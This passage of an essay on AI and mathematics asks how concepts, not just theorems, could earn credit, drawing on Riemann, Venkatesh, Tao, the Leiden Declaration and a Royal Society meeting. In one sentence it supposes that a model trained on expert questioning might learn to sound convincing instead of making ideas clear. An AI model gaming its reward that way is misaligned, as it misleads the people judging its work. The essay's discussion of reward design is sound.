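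Giving credit for theorems also takes judgement, because someone has to decide which conjectures are important, and a proof checker can't do that. But mathematicians usually judge a famous problem to be important before anyone has solved it, so a candidate has less opportunity to influence the standard in their own favour than with a new definition.

### Judging a concept by reading it

Mathematicians sometimes recognise a concept before it has produced a famous theorem. In an 1854 lecture, Bernhard Riemann introduced the general notion of a manifold, a space that can have any number of dimensions and that one can study without reference to a surrounding space. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, points out that this notion got a fully rigorous definition only in the twentieth century. A proof checker would have rejected Riemann's version. The lecture appeared in print in 1868,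 and decades later its geometry became central to Einstein's theory of general relativity.

Avigad credits Matthew Ballard with the point that no reinforcement-learning set-up could have evaluated Riemann's choices, because the benefits were diffuse and came much too late. But human readers gave Riemann credit for them almost half a century before general relativity. Felix Klein, a young mathematician when the lecture appeared, remembered its extraordinary impact on his generation. Much of it seemed dark and difficult to them, yet also of "unfathomable depth". Klein was looking back on a success, though, so his account doesn't show how often young mathematicians were equally impressed by ideas that led nowhere.

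Which concepts mathematicians value may depend on how people think. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh compares his own solution of a competition problem with AlphaProof's. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing as n grows. Venkatesh worked modulo one prime at a time, because division works there and he could reuse what he had learned at school. AlphaProof worked directly modulo ab + 1, which usually isn't prime. This handles all the prime factors of ab + 1 together, but division no longer always works. Venkatesh suggests that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out as a concept partly because it suits human minds.

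Venkatesh also describes a definition that suits people badly. Mathematicians usually define a group with several axioms, but a computer-assisted proof by William McCune showed that one equation in four variables is enough. The two definitions describe the same objects, and the short one has fewer axioms to check, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course. An AI trained on mathematicians' judgements of concepts would learn to avoid definitions like this. That would be right if the aim is human understanding, but the AI could also avoid concepts that would help a machine.

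### What mathematicians propose

In September 2026 about two dozen Fields medallists published an open letter on AI. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* quotes their statement that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Sanderson (2026) asks what other proxy to use in *If math is more than proof*.

Tao made the criticism more sharply in his Caltech lecture on 9 October, arguing that problem-solving was a good proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful". The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and an AI that reaches the solution too quickly may cut them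 short. In Tao's summary, the aim of "Math 2.0" is to use AI to sustain the mathematical community and its understanding. Neither account mentions a way to give credit for a concept.

Tao had offered a more concrete test at a Stanford symposium in the spring. He said the right measure of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). A university could start using this test immediately, and it would reward what he calls proof digestion, which means simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to other work. Someone who had to explain a 17-million-line proof would probably need new definitions, so the test would reward some concepts indirectly. But it can't be used on a concept introduced before any proof. It would also be a slow training signal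 because experts would have to ask the questions, and a model might learn to sound convincing instead of making the idea clear.

Sanderson proposes giving novel and compelling "motivated explanations" academic credit similar to what new proofs have earned. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a new kind of publication, and journals already send work to referees. It would have helped whoever finished Bessis's slide theorem. But Sanderson says mathematicians still need to define "motivated explanation" more firmly, and referees would have to agree on what is compelling, which is the kind of judgement that theorem credit avoids.

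Bessis suggests a scale of mathematical intelligence, like the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A company whose model solved every problem in a First Proof round might have to announce that it had reached level 3 out of 10. The higher levels would cover concept-building and intelligibility. The scale might improve headlines, but he doesn't define the levels and accepts that placing a system on the scale would be subjective, so a developer couldn't yet train a model on it.

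The most formal response is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which a working group published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It lists understanding, clarity and judgement among the products of mathematics. It also warns that people may start choosing research questions because AI can handle them, and that this could distort hiring, funding and recognition. According to the declaration, developers are interested in mathematics because computers can check formal proofs automatically.

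Its recommendations don't include a scheme for crediting concepts. Several protect the existing system by having mathematicians disclose their tools, trace the sources of ideas and keep credit for humans only. Another is that organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated results, which could reveal hidden concepts. The declaration asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the profession's standards, but not to change what they reward in training. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the declaration mostly preserves the culture of mathematics, and calls for new forms of recognition and new standards for tenure, but doesn't set out a scheme either.

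The Royal Society took up the question on 29 October, at a meeting that Jonathan Keating and Ben Green organised. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, Green opened the meeting by saying that there was potential for a golden age but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) reproduces the Society's description of its summary note. The description lists recognition among the topics and says the note reflects a range of views, but doesn't mention an agreed way of giving credit.

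Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Keating has since wondered whether mathematics will become like particle physics, with hundreds of researchers working together to understand a result. That might suit the Riemann proof, but it would make it harder to assign credit for a single concept. If 200 people spent a year on a proof and one of them found the definition that made it clear, someone would have to notice and record who found it.

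In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) question whether mathematicians should tie the worth of their work so closely to results and individual ability. People could perhaps do good mathematics while caring less about credit, but a developer still needs some kind of reward to train a model by reinforcement learning.

### Whether AI developers have changed their targets

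It is unclear whether any developer has changed its rewards in response to mathematicians' complaints, because developers rarely publish their training rewards in full and outsiders have to infer them from announcements and interviews. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying in June that the models' weakness was understanding why they were doing what they were doing. He added that they "don't have broader agendas". He was acknowledging much of what the mathematicians complain about, but his remarks don't show whether OpenAI was training its models differently as a result.

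Since the medallists' letter, developers have still announced their progress mainly as theorems, as OpenAI did with its October manuscripts and Anthropic with the Riemann proof. Anthropic's later, more readable version of that proof is little evidence that it trained its model with a new reward, because a company can ask an already trained model to make a proof more readable.
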